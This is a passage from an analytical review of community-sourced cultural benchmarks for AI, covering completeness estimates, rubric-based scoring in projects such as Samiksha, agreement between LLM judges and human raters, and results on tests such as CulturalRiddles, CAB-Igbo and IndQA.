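Real dishes differ in popularity, which makes the formula's result too low. If 100 common dishes average two mentions each and 100 obscure ones average 0.2, about 95 dishes would get no mentions, but the formula would estimate only 33. The formula therefore gives a minimum rather than a best guess. *Saved in translation?*, which applies the method to medieval French and Dutch literature, favors a reliable minimum over an inaccurate estimate of the total.

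Very small collections may have no items mentioned exactly twice, in which case the formula would divide by zero. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* gives f1 × (f1 − 1) / 2 as the amount to add instead.

### Why repeated answers do not prove completeness

A collection can still be missing a large share of items when new answers have become rare. Collectors usually treat repeated answers as a sign to stop, and *DOSA* reports that people suggested mostly the same artifacts over several rounds of its game.

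The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next mention will be new is f1 / n, where n is the total number of mentions. In the dish example, this is 120 / 600, or 20%. The next mention will therefore be a dish already on the list about 80% of the time, even though at least 47% of the dishes are missing. This happens because forty popular dishes, a fifth of the list, receive 400 of the 600 mentions.

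Weller and colleagues estimated how many items were missing from their free lists. The table compares the number of items people named with the estimated minimum total.

| Topic | People | Items named | Estimated minimum | Largest possible share found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits | 33 | 62 | 73 | 85 |
| Birds | 36 | 121 | 203 | 60 |
| Flowers | 41 | 141 | 251 | 56 |
| Fabrics | 63 | 143 | 753 | 19 |

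Fruits, birds and flowers had reached the usual stopping point, at which each further person would add less than one new item. Stopping would have been reasonable for fruits, but birds and flowers were each still missing at least two-fifths of their items. The researchers could not have predicted this from the number of people, since the topic with the most people had the smallest share of its items collected.

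Hajič and Moss (2025), in *Knowing when to stop*, studied a much larger example, Cantus, a database of Gregorian chant from hundreds of manuscripts. It contained 25,805 different chants for the daily cycle of prayers and was missing at least 20,661 more, so it had at most 56% of the total. Yet only about 5% of the chants that cataloguers added between 1993 and 2020 were new to the database. That rate showed no sign of falling, so further cataloguing was still worthwhile.

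### Testing the method where the answer is known

In *Getting It All from the Crowd*, Trushkowsky, Kraska and colleagues (2012) tested estimates of this kind on lists of known length. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk one cent per item. For US states, the estimates were close to 50 after 150 answers, although workers needed an average of 225 answers to name every state. For the 192 countries then in the United Nations, the estimates were good on average but varied between runs.

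Ice cream flavours have no agreed number, and estimates of the total never settled. After 2,000 answers, the next 100 still included 12 new flavours. Local dishes are more like ice cream flavours than US states, because people keep inventing variations and disagree about which ones count as separate. A minimum number is still useful for such a topic, but a confident claim about the total would not be.

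### What can make the estimate wrong

The method assumes that the people asked draw on roughly the same pool of knowledge. Answers from SPICE's students could show how many more stereotypes similar students would name, but not how many their grandparents would. The result would still be a minimum for India as a whole, since including older people can only add stereotypes, but it might be far too low.

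People also need to answer independently. SPICE's appendix shows that 18 students described Hindus as devotional, and 17 of them attended the same urban university in the south. This may have a local cause, but the classmates may also have discussed their answers. Copying makes a rare item look common, which reduces the number of items mentioned only once and usually lowers the estimate of how much the collection misses.

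A few very active contributors have the opposite effect. People rarely repeat themselves, so if one person supplied every item, each would have one mention and the method would estimate that the full list was endless. In a simulation, Trushkowsky and colleagues found that this distortion was small with more than nine or ten workers if the work was evenly divided. When it isn't, they recommend limiting how many one-mention items the most active workers contribute to the calculation. SPICE's maximum of 15 stereotypes per student has a similar effect.

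Misspellings can inflate the estimate by more than their own number. If 20 of the 120 dishes with one mention are misspellings of popular dishes, the list really has 180 dishes, 100 of which came up once. The estimated minimum then falls by 75, from 380 to 305. Twenty invented dishes would cause the same error, which is a reason to check contributions before estimating. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in another setting, where paraphrases that a program fails to merge make it seem that more remains to be found.

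Merging different dishes is also a mistake. Suppose a researcher wrongly treats 20 different soups with one mention each as ten soups with two mentions each. The list then has 190 dishes, 100 mentioned once and 50 mentioned twice, and the minimum falls to 290. Someone from the area should therefore decide whether two names refer to the same dish, since an outsider may not know that neighbouring villages use different names for one soup, or one name for two different soups.

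### Publishing an estimate with the collection

SPICE reports how many students submitted each stereotype. Anyone could use those figures to calculate a minimum for how many stereotypes the collection misses, by correcting for variant wording and counting the stereotypes submitted by one student and by two. Dev, Goyal and colleagues did not do this, although they state clearly that the list is incomplete. Many stereotypes probably came from very few students, since even the examples they describe as commonly submitted came from only 15 to 24 of the 655.

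Estimates like this seem to be rare for cultural tests of AI, but Luggen et al. (2019) set a close precedent with Wikidata. *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs* treats volunteers' edits as repeated sightings of Wikidata's entries and uses them to estimate how complete different classes are. A project that takes its landmarks from Wikidata could publish a similar figure. A community-sourced collection mainly needs to keep a count of how many people gave each item. Many projects lose these counts when they remove duplicates, and no one can recover them from the finished list.

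The same counts help with budgeting. Trushkowsky and colleagues tested a formula that predicts how many new items further answers will bring. If M is the estimated number of missing items and p is the chance that the next mention is new, then m more mentions should add about M × [1 − (1 − p/M)^m] new items. With 180 missing dishes and a 20% chance, the next 100 mentions should add about 19 new dishes. Collecting 600 more mentions instead of 100, which would double the work so far, should add about 88. These predictions are less reliable for topics with a very long tail. After 1,000 ice cream answers, the formula predicted about 18 new flavours in the next 100, but there were 30.

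A builder can also use the prediction to check whether the sample was too narrow. Suppose the first 600 mentions came from students, and the next 100 come from people over 60. If those 100 mentions add about 19 new dishes, the two groups probably know mostly the same dishes. If they add 50, the earlier minimum mostly reflected what students know, and the remaining budget would be better spent on collecting from older people.

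How much missing items matter depends on what the test is for. A list that covers 80% of mentions may be enough to test whether a chatbot knows the dishes people usually talk about, but the missing dishes matter much more when the aim is to find what models don't know.

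## What changes when communities decide what is tested and how answers are scored?

In most of the projects described so far, local people supplied facts and researchers decided how to turn them into a test. Communities can also help decide which questions matter and what makes an answer good. These decisions can change a model's score even when nobody disputes the facts. In Chinese, for example, "giving a clock" sounds like a phrase for seeing someone off at a funeral. If a user asks whether to give a Chinese colleague a clock as a retirement present, someone has to decide whether a good answer must mention this. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, is developing a test in which partners in each region make such decisions. Its listed partners are research centres, AI safety bodies and technology companies, which have local expertise but don't necessarily speak for ordinary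 residents.

An answer can also be accurate and still fail the person who asked. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives the example of a woman whose husband sometimes hits her. She wants to be safe but doesn't want to send him to jail. A chatbot cites the relevant section of India's domestic violence law and tells her how to complain to an official. Someone checking the answer against the statute would mark it correct. An answer based on a helpline counsellor's experience would instead offer her a confidential number to call, and one based on the work of legal aid groups would explain that a protection order is different from jail.

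### Samiksha: questions people would really ask

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public involvement in AI, built a large test of this kind with Microsoft Research India and Karya, the data platform that DOSA used. *Samiksha*, a 2026 report by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, describes how they began by interviewing civil society organisations that work in healthcare, law, finance and education. The report gives their number as 14, but its breakdown of four, four, three and two adds up to 13. All the organisations took part unpaid. Seven had already launched chatbots, so they knew what people ask such tools.

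The researchers grouped what they heard into eight themes for each of the four domains, plus a category for everything else. The legal themes, for example, include family and marriage, fraud, and property. Karya then trained paid native speakers to draw on their own lives and write questions on these themes that they really wanted answered.

Language experts rejected questions that sounded like a textbook or an exam, were too general, repeated the name of the theme, revealed personal information or closely followed the examples. This left 23,785 questions in 11 languages, including Indian English, an average of about 540 for each combination of language and domain.

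Rejecting exam-style questions changes what the test measures, because people's problems often lack the agreed answer that exam questions usually have. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier healthcare pilot in three languages. One writer had diabetes but didn't feel like taking medication. Another said that older women at home wanted babies breastfed immediately after birth, but hospital doctors prevented it. A useful answer has to address the family situation as well as the medical question.

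The questions still had biases. In the pilot, an example about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites. Questions that people wrote for the task were also less urgent than the ones they ask in practice. The team tried adding real questions from a chatbot's logs, but left them out of the evaluation because many made little sense without the rest of the conversation. The pilot therefore probably had too few questions about emergencies, where a bad answer can do the most harm. Its 15 writers were aged 19 to 36 and all used chatbots regularly, so they could speak better for current users than for people who have never tried a chatbot.

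### Scoring answers without an answer key

For Samiksha, Hamna and colleagues turned the organisations' advice into a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring answers, instead of writing an answer key. They explain that reference answers would take a lot of expert time to write, that many of the questions have no single right answer, and that an official answer could bring back the institutional bias they wanted to avoid.

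The organisations didn't always agree. One valued a reassuring answer even if it was slightly optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references. Community health workers reportedly preferred short answers, and patients preferred longer ones. The researchers had to combine this advice, so the final standard was partly their own.

For the full test, they revised the pilot's rubric. Native speakers scored each answer on four criteria, and the overall score was the average.

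| Criterion | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | No problems | One problem | Two or more problems |
| Language | No problems | One problem | Two or more problems |
| Trust | Would trust it completely | Would trust it after checking | Would want an expert to check it |
| Local knowledge | Complete understanding | Partial understanding | No understanding |

Some of the organisations' advice didn't fit the test format. They said that a good reply often begins by asking for details that people tend to leave out. But each test consisted of one question and one answer, so a model that asked for more information would probably have lost points for not fully answering.

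Bhat and colleagues found that some Bengali answers gave users in India advice meant for Bangladesh, a mistake that native speakers in India noticed at once. When a user asked whether it was safe to pay an electricity bill online, the answer recommended Bangladeshi payment services. Another answer cited Bangladeshi labour law to someone asking about paid leave for training, and a third mixed the two countries' rules on returning a dress in the wrong size. The researchers hadn't told the models where the user lived, and Bangladesh has more Bengali speakers than India, so the guess was reasonable. Still, it would have been better to ask which country the user was in. Bhat and colleagues agree and plan to test this separately.

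### GPT-5 came last in one ranking and second in another

People evaluated 14 models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, all of which newer models have since overtaken. They scored some answers individually and chose the better answer from pairs of others. The researchers also had language models do both tasks.

| Who judged, and how | First place | GPT-5's place |
|---|---|---|
| People, one answer at a time | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Last of 14 |
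| People, in pairs | Gemma 3 27B | 2nd of 14 |
| Language models, one answer at a time | GPT-5 | 1st of 17 |
| Language models, in pairs | GPT-5 | 1st of 14 |

When people scored answers one at a time, the best model averaged 2.68 and GPT-5 averaged 2.43. Each score is the average of four criteria on a three-point scale, so the gap of 0.25 means that GPT-5 lost about one more point per answer, which could be a single extra flaw. Most of the other models were much closer together. The standard deviation across models was 0.06, or about one point in every four answers.

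Chance is unlikely to explain GPT-5's two positions. Five models had about 4,000 single evaluations each and the rest about 1,000. If we assume a plausible standard deviation of 0.5 for individual answer scores, the margin of error for 1,000 evaluations would be about 0.03. An error of that size could reorder the models in the middle of the table, but it couldn't account for a gap of 0.25.

GPT-5's single scores could also have been low because stricter evaluators happened to judge its answers. Strictness matters less in paired comparisons, where the same person judges both answers. But GPT-5 scored poorly in all four domains and in most languages, and different native speakers evaluated each language, so this would have had to happen by chance many times.

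The way the rubric counts flaws is a better explanation. Suppose one answer explains every step of getting a loan but is too long and includes an irrelevant paragraph, so it gets 1 point for content. Another answer is clear but leaves out half the steps, which counts as one problem, so it gets 2. Someone who saw both might still prefer the first. This explanation fits Bhat and colleagues' description of GPT-5's answers as wordy and full of jargon and abbreviations, with language mistakes outside English.

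However, flaw counting can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 also came last on trust, which evaluators rated by choosing one of three options. Perhaps people who had just noted several language mistakes were less willing to trust the answer. The researchers could test this by having people score answers one at a time, without the list of flaws, and seeing whether GPT-5 still came last.

The answers also seemed better when people rated them singly than when they compared them in pairs. Single answers averaged 2.57 out of 3, but people comparing pairs said that both answers were bad 23.8% of the time and that both were good only 0.6% of the time. The 0.6% figure means little, since someone who likes both answers can still choose one. The 23.8% figure is hard to reconcile with such a high average, unless seeing two answers helped people notice what each one lacked.

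Which model ranks best for India therefore depends on how the researchers asked their question. An organisation choosing a chatbot should give more weight to people's comparisons of answers, preferably in its users' language, since GPT-5 came first in Kannada and Telugu by that method. A developer improving a model would learn more from the list of flaws. Either way, models a few hundredths of a point apart should count as tied.

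### When language models do the scoring

Human evaluation is slow, so developers often use LLM judges, which are large language models that score other models' output. Bhat and colleagues used four LLM judges, whose rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.27 with the human rankings. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For 14 models, a tau of 0.27 means that the rankings agreed on about 58 of 91 pairs and disagreed on about 33. Two unrelated rankings would have a tau at least that far from zero about a fifth of the time.

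The LLM judges agreed with one another 92% of the time when comparing answers, but that consistency is poor evidence that they were right. Hamna and colleagues found a similar pattern in the pilot, where two LLM judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other and about 0.13 with people's scores. The LLM judges also gave nearly every answer a high score. Disagreement among the human evaluators would lower their correlation with any judge, but it wouldn't explain why GPT-5 went from last place to first.

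Different instructions may explain part of the gap. When comparing answers, Samiksha's LLM judges had criteria that covered helpfulness, accuracy, clarity, completeness and safety, but not local relevance. When scoring answers one at a time, they used almost the same rubric as people and still put GPT-5 first, so better instructions alone would probably not close the gap.

Showing the LLM judges examples of human scores made them agree more closely with people. With a judge based on Sarvam-M, an Indian model, Kendall's tau rose by 80% and GPT-5 fell from first place to sixth. Developers would need to keep collecting human scores, because a judge shown human scores for one generation of models may misjudge the next.

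LLM judges have an advantage with material that could distress people. *Pariksha* (2024), an earlier project in ten Indian languages, collected 90,000 evaluations from Karya's workers. It used language models for the safety evaluation because of ethical concerns about giving that work to people.

### Community rubrics for images

A rubric can also record what a community considers a good picture of something it owns or uses. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, worked with 10 blind and low-vision people in the UK, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. They wrote rubrics for six artifacts:

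- a guide cane and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille
- the mridangam, a drum, and pallanguzhi, a board game, from Tamil Nadu
- the kasavu saree and the chundan vallam, a long racing boat, from Kerala.

Researchers who belonged to these communities chose the artifacts. In workshops, participants said which AI-generated images could represent each artifact and why. The UK workshops also included real photographs. Blind participants heard a description of each image and could discuss it with a sighted partner they had invited. Everyone then listed what a good picture had to show.

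The researchers turned these comments into yes-or-no criteria. They left out points that participants disagreed about, such as whether a guide cane could have red tape, and points that seemed less essential. An image counted as culturally appropriate only if it met every criterion. Participants influenced the criteria, but the researchers wrote the final version, as in Samiksha.

The rubrics matched the participants' majority view on more than 80% of the workshop images. This is weak support for the rubrics, since the researchers had written them from the same workshop discussions. The mridangam rubric rejected all 16 images, which still counted as 88% agreement because the participants had rejected 14 of them.

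#### What GPT-4o got wrong

For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to write its own rubrics. Its rubric for the braille notetaker required a screen that gives visual feedback, which a blind person cannot use. Its rubric for the mridangam left out the black circular patch on each head, which gives the drum its tone. Its rubric for the kasavu saree was much closer to the community's, although it allowed silk where participants insisted on cotton.

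The researchers generated only one rubric per artifact and judged the results themselves, so this comparison can't show how often models make such mistakes. Newer models probably know more about braille notetakers, but Johnson and colleagues argue that communities would still be needed because they contribute preferences as well as facts. Some notetakers have an ordinary keyboard and others have a braille one, so a picture of either would be accurate. Blind participants consistently preferred pictures with the braille keyboard, which draws attention to reading by touch and supports their campaigns for more public investment in accessible technology.

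The argument is sound, since factual knowledge can't settle which of two accurate pictures a community would like others to see. But the finished rubric accepts either keyboard, so an image would get the same score whether or not it matched the participants' preference. A rubric could score such preferences separately, so that an accurate picture wouldn't be marked wrong for failing to match them.

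#### Applying the rubrics automatically

The researchers then generated 50 new images of each artifact. GPT-4o and one researcher who had run the workshops each applied the rubric to these images. They agreed on 78% to 88% of images, depending on the artifact. The last column of the table shows the agreement that a program would reach by rejecting every image.

| Artifact | Images the researcher approved (%) | GPT-4o's agreement with the researcher (%) | Agreement from rejecting everything (%) |
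|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40 | 84 | 60 |
| Braille notetaker | 8 | 82 | 92 |
| Pallanguzhi | 18 | 78 | 82 |
| Mridangam | 10 | 84 | 90 |
| Kasavu saree | 12 | 88 | 88 |
| Chundan vallam | 0 | 83 | 100 |

GPT-4o beat this trivial program only for the guide cane. It was good at simple visual features, such as whether a cane was white, where it agreed with the researcher 98% of the time. It agreed only 39% of the time on whether the braille dots formed valid cells, which is essential to anyone who reads braille.

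People who hadn't attended the workshops also had trouble with some of the rubrics. A second researcher agreed with the first on only 64% of the guide cane images. For the saree images, the two often disagreed about what "heavy embellishment" meant. Participants had accepted a decorated border but not extra decoration on the body of the saree, and the written criterion didn't explain this. Adding pictures of borderline cases would help preserve what participants meant.

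### Can people without medical training judge medical answers?

Most local people can't judge whether advice about a medicine is right, though they can judge a picture of their own boat. In the healthcare pilot, evaluators found it hard to judge accuracy even when the researchers asked only for a general impression, so Bhat and colleagues replaced the accuracy question with one about trust.

People can reliably say whether they trust advice, and this is useful to know because advice that nobody trusts won't help anyone. Trust scores also seem to reflect more than good writing, since legal answers that scored well on content and language were trusted least.

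But trust can't replace accuracy. Suppose one chatbot is right 95% of the time, and users completely trust half of its answers and would check the rest. Another is right 80% of the time, and users completely trust 90% of its answers and would check the rest. On Samiksha's scale, the first would score 2.5 for trust and the second would do better, with 2.9. But if people trusted right and wrong answers equally, the second would be more dangerous, because 18% of its answers would be both wrong and completely trusted, compared with 2.5% of the first's. An answer also loses a point on this scale if someone would check it first, which is often sensible with medical or legal advice.

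Lay evaluators may also mark down information that keeps people safe. When someone asked in Malayalam whether breastfeeding mothers need medicine to produce more milk, one answer named two drugs, mentioned their side effects and warned against taking them without a prescription. Evaluators scored it poorly, partly because it was too technical. The complaint was fair because they had to understand the answer, but a developer who trained a model to raise this score might end up removing the warning instead of simplifying it.

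Experts noticed risks that the rubric would miss. At Samiksha's healthcare workshop, they said a chatbot should never suggest yoga or home remedies alongside advice to seek urgent care, because someone afraid of a diagnosis might choose the remedy and delay treatment. A familiar home remedy could even raise an answer's score for local knowledge.

The Collective Intelligence Project says that experts reviewed a representative sample of the community's evaluations and confirmed that they matched expert judgment, but the evidence in the report is much weaker than this suggests. The report describes workshops in which 11 experts from six organisations discussed a small selection of mostly English answers. There was no workshop for law, and the report gives no rate of agreement between the experts and the community.

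Hamna and colleagues had already called for a separate expert rubric for accuracy and safety, which is a better solution than relying on trust. Doctors and lawyers would only need to check a sample. Reviewing 200 randomly chosen healthcare answers and 200 legal ones for each of the 14 models would take 5,600 checks, less than a fifth of the number of single evaluations Samiksha collected. For a model that gave wrong answers 10% of the time in one domain, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. If native speakers rated the same answers for trust, the researchers could also measure how often people would believe a wrong one.

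## What do tests of local knowledge show about AI models?

The best recent models know a good deal about local life, but they do very badly on some communities. For *CulturalRiddles* (October 2026), Nguyen, Hu and colleagues had 167 volunteers write in their own languages 6,191 riddles about 62 communities. One riddle from Luxembourg reads "The black party", and the answer is the Christian Social People's Party. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79.4% of the riddles, GPT-5.5 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 66.0%. In the eight hardest communities, six in Africa and two in Indonesia, Gemini averaged 43% and GPT-5.5 39%. No model scored above 22% in Lumasaba, a language of Uganda, or in Mongondow, a language of Indonesia.

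Newer models have replaced all three. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, took only a crossword version of the test and placed 88.3% of the answers correctly. The crossword gave the model word lengths and crossing letters and left out several languages, so this score can't be compared with Gemini's 79.4%. The score is weak evidence that results are still improving, and it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra can solve the riddles from Uganda.

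Models also rarely answer "I don't know". The prompt instructed them to do so when they didn't know the answer, but they did in only 0.8% of the responses scored by people or simple rules. In 24% of those responses, they gave an answer that was made up or unrelated to the riddle.

### Does web search help?

If the missing facts are online, a model with web search should be able to find them. *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested this with questions about 526 US counties. OpenAI's o3 model wrote 4,662 of the questions from local news and 4,000 from Reddit discussions. The other 6,120 came from official statistics and asked for a number or a comparison between counties. No residents wrote questions for the test, though some had written the Reddit posts.

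The researchers tested 13 models and configurations from 2024 and 2025, including two models both with and without search.

| Model | Other questions, no search (%) | Other questions, search (%) | Numbers, no search (%) | Numbers, search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 56.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0 | 35.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

The abstract gives Gemini's gain from search as 13.6 points, but that figure matches a comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model that scored 43.2%. Compared with the same model without search, the gain is 4.3 points. With search, GPT-4.1 declined to answer about 7% of the non-numerical questions, which explains part of the fall in its score. Assuming unanswered questions were counted as wrong, it answered only about 38% of the rest correctly.

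The low scores on numerical questions are weak evidence about the kind of knowledge residents have. An answer had to be within 2% of the official figure, and few people know their county's median income that precisely.

Search has had mixed results in other tests too. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from August 2025 on 2,610 questions about everyday situations in 51 regions. Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 37.9% to 44.5%, the highest in the study, but made almost no difference to Alibaba's Qwen models. On the riddles, search lowered GPT-5.5's score by 11.8 points. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that search may strengthen obvious associations. In one Kenyan riddle, the "home of the Lunatic Express" is the Railway Museum in Nairobi, but several models named the Uganda Railway, which the nickname refers to.

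Search seems to work better when the relevant information is already in a database. *ATLAS-Bench* (Zhang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) gave models search tools and a fixed collection of records about places in three regions. GPT-6-Luna, a late-2026 model, had a factual accuracy of 95.6%. This measures how well it used the records rather than what it already knew. Such a model could probably make good use of knowledge collected from a community.

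### Choosing the right answer and explaining it

A high score can be misleading too. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) presents CAB-Igbo, a test about the Igbo people of southern Nigeria. Its 296 questions draw on community sources and cover family, festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and etiquette. Native speakers checked every question and changed or removed those they couldn't agree on. Each question exists in English and Igbo, and in two formats. In one format the model chooses from four options, and in the other it has to explain the answer in two to four sentences without seeing any options.

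The researchers tested eight models, all old by late 2026. A native-speaking linguist graded the models' explanations for 59 of the questions. On those questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 26.0% of the time. GPT-4o mini chose correctly 87.0% of the time and explained correctly 2.3% of the time. Poor language was not the reason, since GPT-4o mini and three other mid-ranked models averaged at least 1.74 out of 2 for language quality but no more than about 0.1 for cultural accuracy.

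The wrong options may have made the right answer too easy to choose. One question is about an Igbo proverb on sharing resources with the extended family first. According to one wrong option, people must divide everything into equal individual portions to promote "absolute egalitarianism". Someone who knew nothing about the Igbo could guess that a traditional proverb doesn't mean this.

Uzor and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice questions reward pattern-matching. This is plausible, but the gap alone doesn't prove it, because people also find it easier to recognise an answer than to recall and explain one. A more direct test would be to show models the options without the question. If they still chose correctly, they would have to be relying on the wording of the options.

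The size of the gap also depends on a single human grader, who may have been strict. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the other models' explanations, it gave much higher marks for accuracy. The researchers treat this as a failure of the AI judge, but they would need a second human grader to tell whether the AI was lenient or the first grader was strict, and they plan to add one. Short answers are easier to grade. On the riddles, pairs of native speakers agreed on whether answers were correct with a kappa of 0.80, and AI judges agreed with them about as well.

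### Does it help to ask in the local language?

Models usually understand English best, but much of what they have read about a place may be in another language. In *The Masked Advantage* (June 2026), Zhang, Fei and colleagues tried to separate these two effects across 13 languages and about 80 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked each model multiple-choice questions in both English and the local language, some general and some requiring local knowledge. The local questions came from existing regional tests, many of them based on exams, rather than from community sourcing.

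The researchers estimated each model's ability separately for each language and kind of question, using a standard formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

They then calculated how much a model's ability changed when the questions switched from English to the local language. The change on general questions measures how well the model handles the language. Subtracting it from the change on local questions leaves the part that language skill doesn't explain, which they call the knowledge gap.

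In Telugu and Nepali, for example, ability was on average 1.22 lower than in English on general questions but only 0.27 lower on local ones, a knowledge gap of 0.95. A model that got 80% of both kinds right in English would get about 54% of the general questions and 75% of the local ones right in Telugu or Nepali. It would still do better on local questions in English, but by much less than expected from its language skills.

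The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of model-language combinations. Even without the correction, models on average answered local questions better in Chinese and French than in English, and the four commercial models did better in most languages than in English.

Translation could produce the same pattern, however. The general questions were translated from English and the local questions into English, so any damage from translation affected the local-language versions of the general questions and the English versions of the local ones. Both effects make the local language look better for local questions than for general ones. Native speakers removed poor translations, but even a good translation can lose a hint in a name or phrase. Models may also have seen some of the original questions in training, which would have the same effect.

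Other studies suggest that the best language for testing a model depends on how well the model knows the local one. Translating CulturALL into English lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 44.5% to 36.4%. But translating riddles from five of the hardest communities into English raised the average score of five models from 22.1% to 32.4%. The same models scored about 69% on riddles from communities whose languages are common online, so translation closed only about a fifth of the gap.

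Much of the difficulty in Lumasaba may come from the language itself. Nguyen and colleagues excluded 38 of the Lumasaba translations because they contained the answer, as in "I am the art of making pottery" for pottery. If the originals were equally direct, anyone who could read them would have needed little local knowledge to answer them.

CAB-Igbo shows that the measured effect of language depends heavily on the question format. Llama 3.3 70B's multiple-choice score fell from 99.0% in English to 46.1% in Igbo, and the drop must come largely from language because the questions were the same. For six of the eight models, the accuracy of explanations didn't change significantly when the questions were in Igbo, which suggests that these models lacked the knowledge in either language. But most of them scored so close to zero in English that their scores had little room to fall. Gemini 2.0 Flash's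 explanation score rose from 0.24 out of 2 in English to 0.78 when the whole prompt was in Igbo.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of Indian culture written by experts rather than ordinary residents. The 261 experts included a Telugu screenwriter, a chess grandmaster and a professor who studies temples in Odisha. They wrote 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. For each question they wrote an ideal answer and a rubric that a model uses to grade responses. Experts can ask harder questions about literature or architecture than most people, but they are less likely to ask about everyday local details, such as the name residents use for a bus stop.

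OpenAI tried the questions on GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5, and some of them on GPT-5, and kept only those that most of these models failed. According to Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site, GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.1%, GPT-4o 20.3%, o3 28.1% and GPT-5 34.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.3%. These results are from November 2025, so they don't show how well current models do.

Selecting questions this way makes it hard to compare models. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. If the builder removes every question the first model got right, that model scores 0% on the remaining 400 and the second scores about 60%, although the two are equally good.

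IndQA used a milder rule, which kept a question if most of the models failed it, but this creates the same bias. OpenAI warns that the selection may put its models at a disadvantage against other companies' models, so GPT-5's lead of 0.6 points over Gemini means little. OpenAI recommends using IndQA to track progress within one family of models. Even then, the first model not used in the selection may appear to improve more than it has.

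The selection also means that GPT-5's score of 34.9% doesn't show that it knows about a third of what Indians know about their culture. The same caution applies to CulturALL, because its annotators tried to make a question harder if at least two of three models had answered it correctly. The riddles had no such rule, but 46% of the writers who answered a survey had tried their riddles on AI tools to judge how hard they were.

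### Other reasons for a low score

Researchers need to rule out problems with the questions and the scoring before concluding that a model lacks knowledge. The table roughly assesses how well four of the tests do this.

| Other explanation | LocalBench | CAB-Igbo | The Masked Advantage | CulturalRiddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer spelled or worded differently | Mostly ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Mostly ruled out |
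| Ambiguous question or clue | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Problems with language or translation | Ruled out | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Wrong answer key | Partly | Mostly ruled out | Partly | Mostly ruled out |
| Unstated location | Ruled out | Partly | Ruled out | Ruled out |

An answer's wording can greatly affect whether it is marked correct. About 47% of the riddle answers that reviewers finally accepted did not exactly match the reference answer, and counting them moved Claude Opus 4.7 from fifth place to third. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of 3,471 model-written questions about India, reports scores based on whether a response contains the exact reference answer, so GPT-5.4 Mini's 37.8% on that measure is probably too low. The AI judge for *Common to Whom?* could accept synonyms, but its instructions required every detail in a correct answer to appear in the reference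 answer too, so a model could lose credit for adding something true.

Ambiguous clues are harder to rule out, especially in riddles. One in Konkani, a language spoken in Goa, describes a layered sweet made at Christmas. The answer is *bebinca*, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered *kuswar*, the platter of Christmas sweets that includes it. The models may have lacked knowledge of *bebinca* or misinterpreted the clue. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which from the final answers. Asking the models "What is *bebinca*?" afterwards would help.

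Answer keys can also be wrong because the question makes no sense locally. Uzor and colleagues point out that BLEnD includes a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving. A model that gave this answer could be marked wrong. In *CulturalRiddles*, a second native speaker checked every riddle and its answer, which should catch most such mistakes.

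Leaving the location out of a question matters most when several countries share a language. Samiksha's evaluators, for example, found Bangladeshi advice in Bengali answers. CulturALL deliberately leaves out the location, so the model has to infer it from clues such as vocabulary. Translating a question into English removes some of those clues, which may help explain why scores fell. By contrast, the riddle prompts named the country, and the local questions in *The Masked Advantage* began with it.

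Some low scores don't reflect a lack of cultural knowledge. GPT-OSS 20B left 60.5% of CAB-Igbo's multiple-choice prompts blank because it used up its output limit on reasoning. Uzor and colleagues scored the blanks as wrong, but 97.0% of the answers the model did give were correct.

The strongest evidence that the models lack local knowledge comes from the translated riddles of the communities whose riddles were hardest. The five models solved fewer than a third of them, even though the prompts were in English and named the country, and the AI judges could accept alternative answers. Some clues may have been unclear or lost meaning in translation. It would help to know how many residents could solve the same riddles.

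### Do community-sourced questions rank models differently?

None of these studies tested the same models on matched sets of community-sourced and web-derived questions about the same places. We therefore don't know whether community sourcing changes which model ranks first or only lowers every model's score.

The closest evidence comes from *Gold vs. Translation*, which compared how 29 models ranked on translated general-knowledge questions and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Kendall's tau between the two rankings ranged from 0.89, which means the tests put about 19 in 20 pairs of models in the same order, to 0.51, which means about three in four. Agreement was lowest for questions about Swedish people and events. After the researchers accounted for model size and language skill, the translated test did not significantly help predict scores on those questions. But the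 Swedish test was also the only one without answer options, so the difference in format may have caused some of the disagreement.

Two earlier projects found no change in how models ranked, though neither used web-derived questions for comparison. The four models tested on DOSA ranked in the same order on the survey's artifacts and on the harder ones that people added later. DeepSeek R1 beat GPT-4o on both the model-written and the human-written answers that Ziems and colleagues collected.

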